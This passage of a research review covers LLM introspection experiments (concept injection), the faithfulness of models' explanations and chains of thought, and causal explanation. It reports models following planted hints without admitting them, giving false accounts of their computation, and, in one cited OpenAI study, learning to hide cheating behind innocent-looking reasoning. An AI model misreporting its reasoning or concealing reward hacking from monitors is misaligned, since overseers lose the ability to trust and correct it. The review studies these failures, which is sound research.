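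These reports depend on the weights they describe. But, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, the training may have stored those weights as a fact about the model, which the model then recalls like any other fact. *Introspection in LLMs* proposes a definition of introspection that excludes such cases. It requires that the representation arise on the spot, so a stored memory of having some preference doesn't count.

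A test built from a model's activations can sometimes be passed without access to them. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model, showed the model some labelled examples, and found that it labelled new sentences well. But Singh and colleagues got equally good results from a classifier that received only the input words, before the network had processed them. When they replaced the groups with arbitrary ones unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

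### Concept injection

We can't distinguish introspection from confabulation by talking to a model, because both can produce the same sentences. In 2025, Lindsey tried putting a known state into a model and checking whether its reports changed to match.

The method, concept injection, first needs a pattern of activations for a concept such as bread. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. The same recording for many other words gives an average, and subtracting it leaves what is particular to bread:

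$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}$$

Later, while the model is processing an unrelated conversation, the program adds this pattern to its activations $h$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

Real activations consist of thousands of numbers per token, but this example uses two. If the recording for bread is (2, 5) and the average is (1, 1), subtracting the average gives the pattern (1, 4). Injecting that pattern at strength 2 adds (2, 8).

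A strong enough injection makes a model write about bread, so the word's appearance alone doesn't prove that the model detected the injection. Lindsey therefore tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. An impulse to write "bread" wouldn't by itself make the model answer "yes", so the model has to report a detection before it mentions the concept, and then name the concept correctly.

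Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was made about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Without an injection, Lindsey saw no false alarms in 100 trials with any of the models Anthropic had released. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, there would have been about a 95% chance of seeing at least one, so the real rate is probably lower. Opus 4 and 4.1 therefore plainly did better than chance.

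The evidence supports only the model's reports that a concept was injected and which concept it was. When Lindsey injected a pattern taken from text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly linked it to loudness or shouting, but also described it as "overly intense". Lindsey had no way to check that description in the experiment and thinks it may be confabulated.

Lindsey found that injecting the same patterns before unrelated questions, to which the model normally answers "no", did not increase the number of "yes" answers. This suggests that the injections don't simply make the model more likely to say "yes". Opus 4.1 also still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials when a reworded prompt let it talk about any concept if it had detected nothing. This makes it less likely that the model claims a detection only so that it can mention the injected concept, such as bread.

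In another experiment, which didn't mention injected thoughts, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own choice and invented a reason for it, as the shoppers did with the stockings. Adding the pattern after the word had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on rereading the conversation.

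This effect was strongest just over halfway through the layers, and the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here. Models may therefore have several narrow mechanisms instead of one general ability to inspect themselves.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lindsey's main success rate combines detecting an injection with naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured these separately in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so false-alarm rates of several per cent can't be ruled out.

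When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the team had injected. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. If the models had even vague access to the content, they should sometimes have guessed a related word, such as "music" or "brass" for "trumpets".

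Qwen's wrong guesses also came early, about 12 words into its reply, while correct ones came after about 43 words on average with injections at one of the later layers tested. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting at the end of the question, Qwen detected injections nearly as often as before but named the right concept much less often, especially after injections in the later layers. They conclude that models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. The right word turns up mainly because the continuing injection pushes the model towards it. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's picture of people, who may notice that something has affected them and then make up what it was.

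Training results support the same conclusion. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model until it detected every injected concept and named 84% of them. But training the model only to detect injections did little to help it name the concepts.

All this counts against the claim that models know what is in their activations. They may still be able to tell that something has changed, but Lederman and Mahowald's controls weaken that claim too. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say so about itself. At a layer where this happened less, it still reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of replies, and agreed in 16% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its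 detection rate for its own injections at that layer, so Lederman and Mahowald still find an introspective effect there. But part of the raw detection rate seems to come from a tendency to answer "yes" to strange questions.

### A signal that the output hides

Some models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an earlier exchange, then switched the injection off before asking the model about it. They had fixed the text of that exchange in advance, so the injection could not alter it. The only remaining trace of the injection was therefore in the activations that the model stores for earlier tokens.

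When asked directly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so its output showed almost no sign of detection. The team then used the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activations into token probabilities as if the network ended there. The injection covered layers 21 to 42 of 64. On injection trials, the probability of "yes" began to rise at about layer 48, came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, and then fell steeply in the last two or three layers.

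The team made the signal clearer by changing the prompt. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier activations, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. If the document had just made the model more likely to say "yes" in general, false alarms would have risen too.

Other changes to the prompt are harder to explain. Without the explanatory document, a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially prominent gave 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding meaningless filler text raised this to 84%. Falsely telling the model that the team had retrained it worked about as well as the true description. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document instead lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. Because the results are so sensitive to wording, they are a poor basis for saying what a model can or can't detect.

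The model's activations also contained information about which concept the team had injected. When the model chose from a list of nine concepts and the team read its answer at layer 62, it identified "programming" almost every time and "death" in 89% of cases, but never "cats" or "bread". This seems to contradict Lederman and Mahowald, but they reply that a trace of the injection can persist without the model recognising it as such. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. In their experiments, the activations held the most information about the concept under a prompt where the model detected injections no better than by guessing.

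Their controls leave some doubt about detection too. Injections hardly changed answers to plain factual questions. But on questions people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points, compared with 39 for the question about injection. Injections may therefore disturb any answer the model is unsure of. *Introspection or entropy?*, which also tests whether injections change answers to unrelated questions, argues that current open models don't meet the conditions for introspection.

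### What produces the "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated where these answers come from, mostly in Gemma 3 27B. They compared the base model with the post-trained model and with a version from which they had removed the activation direction that drives refusals.

| Gemma 3 27B | Reports an injection when there is one (%) | Reports an injection when there is none (%) |
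|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40 | 42 |
| Finished model | 11 | 0 |
| Finished model, refusals removed | 64 | 7 |

The base model reports injections just as often when there are none as when there are, so its answers are uninformative. The finished model's answers are informative, but it misses most injections. Removing refusals made it detect far more of them but also caused some false alarms. Macar and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that this suppresses correct reports. This habit might also explain why the signal disappears in the last layers of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but nobody has tested this.

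The team tested saved versions of another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, to find which stage of training produced this ability. The model still couldn't tell injection trials from ordinary ones after training on example dialogues, but it could after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. The subject of the pairs made little difference, but the contrast within them seems to matter, since training only on the better replies didn't work.

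Macar and colleagues found features in the layers just after the injection that respond to various kinds of disturbance. These features suppress "gate" features in later layers, which otherwise promote the answer "no". Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name switches off default "can't answer" features. Naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detecting an injection from identifying the concept.

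A single "yes" direction shared by some concepts' patterns can't explain all of the model's reports of injected concepts. If it did, reversing a pattern that led the model to say "yes" should push it towards "no". The team took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their patterns, then injected the reverse. In 23% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times.

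The mechanism is therefore more than a bias towards one answer, but this doesn't show that the mechanism represents the model's own states. Features that respond to disturbances and allow the model to answer "yes" could be a more complex version of Singh and colleagues' threshold rule.

### Odd input or altered activations?

In Lindsey's main experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". They prompt the model with the claim that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it. This makes the situation unusual without altering the model's activations. When asked whether its activations were altered, a model that can detect the alteration itself should answer "no" in these trials, while one that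 only detects something unusual should still answer "yes".

| Trial | General push towards "yes" | Detector of anything unusual | Monitor of altered activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, then "Do you detect an injected thought?" | yes | yes | yes |
| Injection, then an unrelated question with the answer "no" | yes | no | no |
| Obsession planted by the prompt, then "Do you detect an injected thought?" | no | yes | no |

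Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also often reported an injected thought when the prompt alone had caused the obsession. A model with only two answers to choose from might reasonably count such an obsession as an injected thought, so Singh and colleagues added a third answer, for manipulation through the text. Llama's accuracy was then close to chance, and it mostly attributed the manipulation to its activations. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Macar and colleagues traced the mechanism, also failed.

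The manipulation was plainly visible in the prompt, so these results are poor for a supposed awareness of one's own activations. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that the models are incapable of introspection, and they expect that training could teach them the distinction. Passing the test wouldn't prove second-order computation either, because a model might recognise some typical mark of an injection without representing its own state. A model with a real monitor might also fail, if the monitor registered a state but not where it came from.

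Singh and colleagues also couldn't test Claude, since outsiders have no access to its activations. In one of Lindsey's experiments, the Claude models could copy out a sentence correctly and also name a concept injected while they processed it, so they keep text and injected content apart to some extent. But the instructions told them which of the two to report, whereas the models Singh and colleagues tested had to work out where the oddity came from.

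In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews the year of research that followed Lindsey's experiment and repeats the main set-ups on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can produce much of what looks like introspection, which generally weakens the case for it. Shiller leaves the question open because only developers can examine the models most likely to introspect. But since open models can give similar answers for other reasons, researchers with access to the closed models need to show that those models' answers are different.

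An obvious first step would be to give Claude the three-answer test. In open models, researchers could also record Macar and colleagues' gate features during trials where only the prompt plants the obsession. If the prompt suppresses the gates as an injection does, the mechanism detects unusual situations in general. If only an injection suppresses them, the network distinguishes a prompt from an injection, and the failures in the three-answer test arise somewhere between the gates and the reply.

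Evidence for second-order computation would have to come from states that arise in a model's ordinary use, because concepts are injected only in experiments. Doubt about an answer is a good candidate. Researchers could look for activations that change a model's stated confidence without changing its answer, and for others that do the reverse. If they found both, the network would have a separate process for judging its answers. To count as a monitor, that process would also have to track changes in the model's doubt when the wording of the question stayed the same.

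## Faithfulness: are a model's stated reasons its real ones?

When users ask a language model why it suspects heart disease or turned down a job applicant, it will nearly always give a reason. The reason is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

If the classifier that rejected the white dog reported that the fur was the wrong colour, its explanation would be faithful but not plausible, because nobody would accept it as a good reason. If it reported that the ears looked like a cat's, people might well believe it, even if the ears had played no part in the decision. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that plausibility can hide unfaithfulness. They cite experiments in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

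Plausibility is fairly easy to measure because researchers can ask people whether an explanation convinces them, although a patient may accept a medical explanation that a doctor would reject. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the model's real reasons to compare with its stated ones. Researchers can trace the computation inside the network, or change the input and check whether the decision changes as the explanation implies.

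In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they combine. The explanation doesn't have to list every computation.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In one simple case, researchers could directly compare a model's explanation with its computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing down any steps. The researchers traced the features behind the answer with the same method used to find the model's default "can't answer" features.

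They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum without needing the exact numbers. Barez and colleagues describe it as using features for adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other determines the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The model then combines the two. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

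When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. This method is correct, and like the real computation, it gets the last digit from the 6 and the 9. But Claude said it carried a 1, while the tracing showed that it used an estimate instead.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them. It had to learn to do sums in its head without any such guidance, and it developed its own method. (The tracing captures only part of the computation and may add artefacts of its own, so it gives a partial picture of that method.)

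Claude's explanation is still useful for checking the sum, because carrying works, but it would mislead someone trying to predict Claude's mistakes. A child who forgets to carry the 1 will get 85, while a model with a poor estimate might get 105 as easily as 85.

### Asking what would change the decision

Claude explained how it had done the sum after giving the answer, and the only way to check the explanation was to look inside the network. Some explanations given after an answer are easier to check. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135. A doctor asks what would have led to the opposite prediction, and the model replies that a blood pressure of 110 would have. The doctor can test this by starting a new conversation and giving the model the same record with a blood pressure of 110.

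Such an altered record is called a counterfactual, and here the model proposes it, rather than an outside search algorithm. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on three small prediction tasks: whether a person earned over 50,000 dollars, whether a house cost over 1.5 million dollars, and whether a patient had heart disease.

Each data set had two to four features and contained every possible combination of their values. The income data, for example, paired 80 ages with 24 levels of education, giving 1,920 imaginary people. The team ran each model on all the combinations, so they knew its exact decision boundary, the line where its predictions switched from one answer to the other.

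A counterfactual is valid if it really does flip the prediction. To measure whether it changes more than it needs to, the team used a distance that averages the change in each of the $n$ features, as a share of that feature's range $r_i$:

$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{r_i}$$

The excess distance is the distance to the model's counterfactual minus the distance to the nearest record that would have flipped the prediction. In the income data, ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years. Suppose the smallest change that would flip the prediction for a 25-year-old is raising the age to 33. That is a distance of (8/79 + 0)/2, or 0.05. If the model proposes an age of 57 instead, the distance is 0.20 and the excess is 0.15.

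When the models were free to propose any change, their changes nearly always flipped the prediction but were larger than necessary. Those from OpenAI's o3 flipped it every time, but went further than needed by an average of 0.16 on incomes, 0.42 on houses and 0.50 on heart disease, where 1 is the full span of the data. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over 1.5 million dollars, it proposed the largest house in the data in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. The model would call that house expensive, but the owner of an ordinary house learns very little about where the model switches from one prediction to the other.

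The team then asked the models for the smallest change that would flip the prediction. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. o3's valid answers were now almost exact, with an excess of 0.02 or less, but only about 40% of its answers were valid. Invalid answers are arguably worse than overshooting. A patient told that a slightly lower blood pressure would have meant "low risk" may act on it, even though the model's prediction would have been the same.

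Mayne and colleagues checked some simpler explanations for the failures. Unstable predictions weren't the main cause. When they reworded the income task in 50 ways, 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. And o3 could measure distance, since it picked the closest of four records in all 1,000 trials.

A model derived from DeepSeek-R1 gave a better clue in its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. In the 30 examples the team read, its reasoning compared distances well but never included a prediction of its own answer for the altered house. It described the decision boundary as if it were another model's. Telling the model to predict its own behaviour raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

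The team notes that standard training doesn't reward a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. Nakkiran and colleagues theorise that text prediction does favour a model anticipating its own answer to the question at hand. But a counterfactual requires the model to anticipate its answer to a different question.

### Do explanations help an observer predict the model?

An explanation may be useful even if the model doesn't know where its decision boundary lies. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The observer, called the predictor, is another language model that sees a patient's record, the first model's verdict on that patient and the record of a slightly different patient. It predicts the first model's verdict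 on the second patient twice, once without the first model's explanation and once with it.

The predictor's accuracy alone would say little about the explanation, because similar patients often get the same verdict. The team therefore measures how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers, which they call the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

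Here $A$ is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. If explanations raise it from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the predictor's mistakes. A score of 0 means the explanations don't help, and a negative score means they make predictions worse.

The team tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. For most topics, both were real records, because invented changes can produce medically implausible patients. The NSG, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across the models. It also varied widely by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

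Randomness in the models' answers accounts for some of the remaining errors. A predictor that always knew each model's most likely answer would score 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models actually scored about 35%, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

A high NSG doesn't by itself show that a model has described its own reasons, because any sensible account of the risks for heart disease might help predict how a sensible model will judge the next patient. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same verdict.

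| Model family | NSG with own explanations (%) | NSG with another family's explanations (%) | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |

The models' own explanations worked better than other models' explanations in all five families, even when the other models were stronger. The team takes this as evidence of privileged access. Some of the advantage may come from the chain of thought, which only the model itself has seen, but the Gemma models don't write one and had a small advantage too. Still, another model's explanation gave roughly 90% of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned was information about the case that any competent model could have provided.

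The average also doesn't show how badly some explanations failed. For about 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight on again. The sex of the victims evidently affected the choice, but the explanation didn't mention it.

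The models apparently had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. On the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead when the second person had a different education or occupation, but not when sex, race or age differed, so hidden social bias doesn't seem to be the usual cause.

These results are compatible with the failures on counterfactuals, because a model can know which factors matter, and in which direction, without knowing exactly where its verdict would change. For example, a model might say that it suspects heart disease because of the patient's age and blood pressure. A predictor shown a patient ten years younger, with normal blood pressure, can then guess that the verdict will change. But the explanation doesn't reveal whether lowering the pressure from 135 to 128 would be enough to change it, which is what a smallest-change counterfactual has to get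 right.

The two experiments also required different levels of precision. The predictors saw ages and other numbers grouped into broad bands, such as 40 to 50 years, and still made at least 63% of their original mistakes after reading the explanations. The models tested for NSG were also newer, so part of the difference could be due to progress in the models.

### Planted hints

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer and computes the answer with that text as part of its input. The written reasons can therefore be real causes of the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

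Anthropic traced examples of both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in Claude. To compute the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and features for that step were active. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have calculated the value, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation. They then added a hint that the final answer was 4. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude worked backwards from the hint, found that the cosine would have to be 0.8, and wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated it.

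Tracing even a short prompt takes hours of human work, so most researchers use a quicker test. They plant a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model answers C only when the hint is present, the hint presumably caused that answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models often then chose that letter and justified their answers at length, without ever mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

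In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave six types of hint to models trained to reason before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a detailed explanation isn't a sign of faithfulness.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with the same six types of hint on 12 open models and found that acknowledgement rates varied much more widely, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Models least often acknowledged hints that encouraged them to stay consistent with an earlier answer (35.5%) and hints that appealed to the opinion of the user or an expert (53.9%).

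All these rates depend on the scoring method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the difference between 40% and 90% is too large for scoring to explain.

Someone who reads only the final answer will see the hint mentioned far less often than these rates suggest. In the companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 responses that gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint and searched the chain of thought and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint.

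| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4 |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4 |
| Answer only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 11.8 |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest acknowledgement rate, mentioned the hint only in its chain of thought in 92.5% of these responses. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used no hint-related words in 819 visible answers. Qwen3.5-27B was the most open, mentioning the hint only in its chain of thought in 19.6% of its responses.

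The word search is crude. It counts ordinary words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which a model might use without referring to the hint, and it misses paraphrases. The model would also have given some of the wrong answers without the hint, so in those cases there was no influence to admit. But these problems don't easily explain why the words are so common in the chain of thought and so rare in the answer, though part of the difference may be that the chain of thought is usually longer.

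A more general weakness of hint tests is that better models fall for hints less often. Mayne and colleagues cite this as a reason to measure predictions instead, since there will always be similar cases on which a model's verdict should change. Hints are also an unusual kind of influence. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A low score may therefore partly reflect what the model treats as worth mentioning.

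### When the written reasoning steers the answer

Researchers use hint tests to look for causes that a model's written reasoning leaves out. They can also check whether the written steps affect the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue from there. In an arithmetic problem, they might change a 2 to a 7. If the model still reaches the right answer, the corrupted step didn't determine it.

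| Questions | Gemma 2 9B: wrong answers (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong answers (%) | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B: wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.9 | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 22.3 | 62.8 | 2.7 |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9 | 65.5 | 16.8 |

Gemma almost always ignored the corrupted step in easy mathematics but followed it in about 40% of the hard reasoning problems. The type of corruption doesn't explain the difference, because the same kind of numerical change misled Gemma in 3.9% of easy problems and 64.5% of problems that required a long chain of arithmetic. The rate also varied within general knowledge, where the format was always the same, from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a set of questions about global facts.

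Llama showed the same trend. The DeepSeek model didn't follow it consistently, and it resisted errors much better overall, perhaps because it had learned to check its work during training. Human annotators also thought the automatic scoring had counted too many errors on the hard problems. In a random sample of Gemma's continuations, they put the rate at 24% for hard reasoning, 15% for general knowledge and 0% for easy mathematics, so the trend remains but is less steep. All three models are small, and Jia and Mu didn't test any with 70 billion parameters or more.

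Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found a similar trend without planting any mistakes. They stopped a model's chain of thought after each step and had the model finish it 50 times. The share of attempts that reach the model's original answer shows how settled that answer already is. They counted a step as consequential if it caused a lasting shift of more than 10 percentage points in this share.

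On the hardest competition problems, nearly every response by the small Qwen3 models had at least one consequential step. Such responses were less common on easier problems, where the answer was often settled before the reasoning began. (A step without a measurable effect may still be necessary. If a model is certain to work out some intermediate result, writing it down doesn't change the odds.)

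The team also combined this measurement with a planted hint. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 descriptions of people's behaviour and asked whether the person was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. With a hint towards one verdict, the model gave that verdict 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained such a step. The hint had mostly settled the verdict before the model began reasoning.

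This makes it risky to generalise from hint tests to hard problems. A model needs its chain of thought least when it has a strong hint. On a hard problem without one, it may be unable to reach the answer any other way.

Even there, readers can't easily pick out the steps that matter. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check. The first check had no effect on its chances of reaching its final answer, while the second, worded almost the same, raised them from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues asked other language models to find the steps that mattered from the text, and the best did only slightly better than chance. Training models for this task helped considerably when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right.

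### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought alone is not a faithful explanation of a model's answer. By their standard, the answer would have to depend on the stated steps, no critical cause could be missing, and the reasoning would have to be sound. A model that uses a hint without mentioning it leaves out a critical cause. When a model silently ignores a corrupted step, its answer doesn't depend on that step.

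They also doubt that better training will solve the problem completely, because a network does many things at once while text presents one thing after another. A model asked for the square root of 144 may recall that 12 × 12 is 144 and also arrive at 12 by other routes. Each route may be real, but the text describes at most one of them, and deleting the line about 12 × 12 doesn't change the answer because the other routes still lead to it.

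They are partly concerned with how other researchers use chains of thought. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on the subject, and it classified 21.7% as relying on chain of thought as an account of the model's internal computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

Defenders of chain of thought reply that it can be informative without being complete. Someone monitoring a model for misconduct needs to see only some trace of it in the text, not every cause of the model's actions. A model may also be unable to carry out a complicated plan without writing parts of it down, and the experiments with corrupted steps give this argument some support. Reading the chain of thought has already helped researchers catch models cheating on their tasks during training. Mayne and colleagues add that chains of thought, like explanations written for users, help predict a model's answers to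 similar questions.

Barez and colleagues accept much of this and recommend that developers keep using chain of thought for monitoring, but they object to treating it as sufficient evidence of how a model reached its decision. In medicine, for instance, a model might reach a diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data, then justify it from textbook knowledge. A doctor can use the justification to check this diagnosis. But if the matching relies on something irrelevant, the same fault will affect other patients, and the textbook reasons won't reveal it.

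The experiments partly support this, because what a chain of thought contains is better evidence than what it omits. In Young's word search, about 88% of the responses that followed a hint had a related word in the chain of thought, so a monitor reading it would usually have had some evidence of the hint. In the other 12%, the monitor would have found no mention of the hint, just as in a response that no hint had influenced.

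A chain of thought can influence a model's answer without being faithful. When Gemma follows a corrupted step to a wrong answer, the text has affected the result, but this doesn't show that the text describes the computation that produced each step. Some of the benefit of writing before answering may not come from the meaning of the words. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after training with meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, which gave them extra computation but no written reasons.

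How informative a model's chain of thought remains also depends on what developers reward. In a 2025 experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model during training for chains of thought that revealed cheating. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept cheating.

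## Correlation and cause: how a model's grounds differ from a human reason

Even a faithful explanation, such as "the fur was the wrong colour", can disappoint the person who asked, because fur colour doesn't decide whether an animal is a dog. When people ask for a reason, they generally expect to learn what makes something happen in the world, but the model may actually have relied on a pattern that merely held in its training data.

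### What people expect of an explanation

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. One finding is that people who ask why an event happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some other event they had in mind. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. If a user asks why it chose "spider" over "beetle", a good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. That answer wouldn't help someone who wonders why the program didn't choose "octopus", because octopuses also have eight limbs.

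People also select which causes to mention when they explain an event. A house fire started by a dropped cigarette also needs oxygen, but people normally mention only the cigarette. Their choice depends on what they are contrasting the event with and on what the listener already knows.

Finally, Miller finds that people are dissatisfied with a statistical pattern unless they also hear what causes it. Miller's program explains its rule that spiders have eight legs by citing its training pictures, in which nearly all the eight-legged animals had the label "spider". This explanation accurately describes how the program learned the rule, but it doesn't give the cause of the pattern.

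Philosophers disagree about what a cause is. On one common account, a cigarette caused a fire if the fire would not have happened without it. People seem to think this way. In an experiment that Miller describes, participants judged whether one ball had knocked another through a gate, and eye-tracking showed them following the path the second ball would have taken without the collision.

### Three levels of causal question

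The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels:

- **Association:** what does one fact tell us about another? For example, how often do pneumonia patients with asthma die?
- **Intervention:** what happens if someone changes something? How many of these patients would die if the hospital sent them home?
- **Counterfactual:** what would have happened in a case that is already over? Would this patient, who survived in intensive care, have survived at home?

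A correlation between two things doesn't show what would happen if someone changed one of them. In an example from *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023), countries that eat more chocolate per person also have more Nobel laureates per person, with a correlation of 0.79. National wealth probably explains both, so a government that handed out chocolate would not gain any laureates. A mathematical result called the causal hierarchy theorem shows more generally that, without further assumptions about what causes what, no number of observations can determine the effect of an intervention.

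### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known medical example, a research project from the mid-1990s. The project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient.

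Another system in the project was less accurate but produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana recalled in an abstract for AAAS, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the team asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and get to a doctor sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

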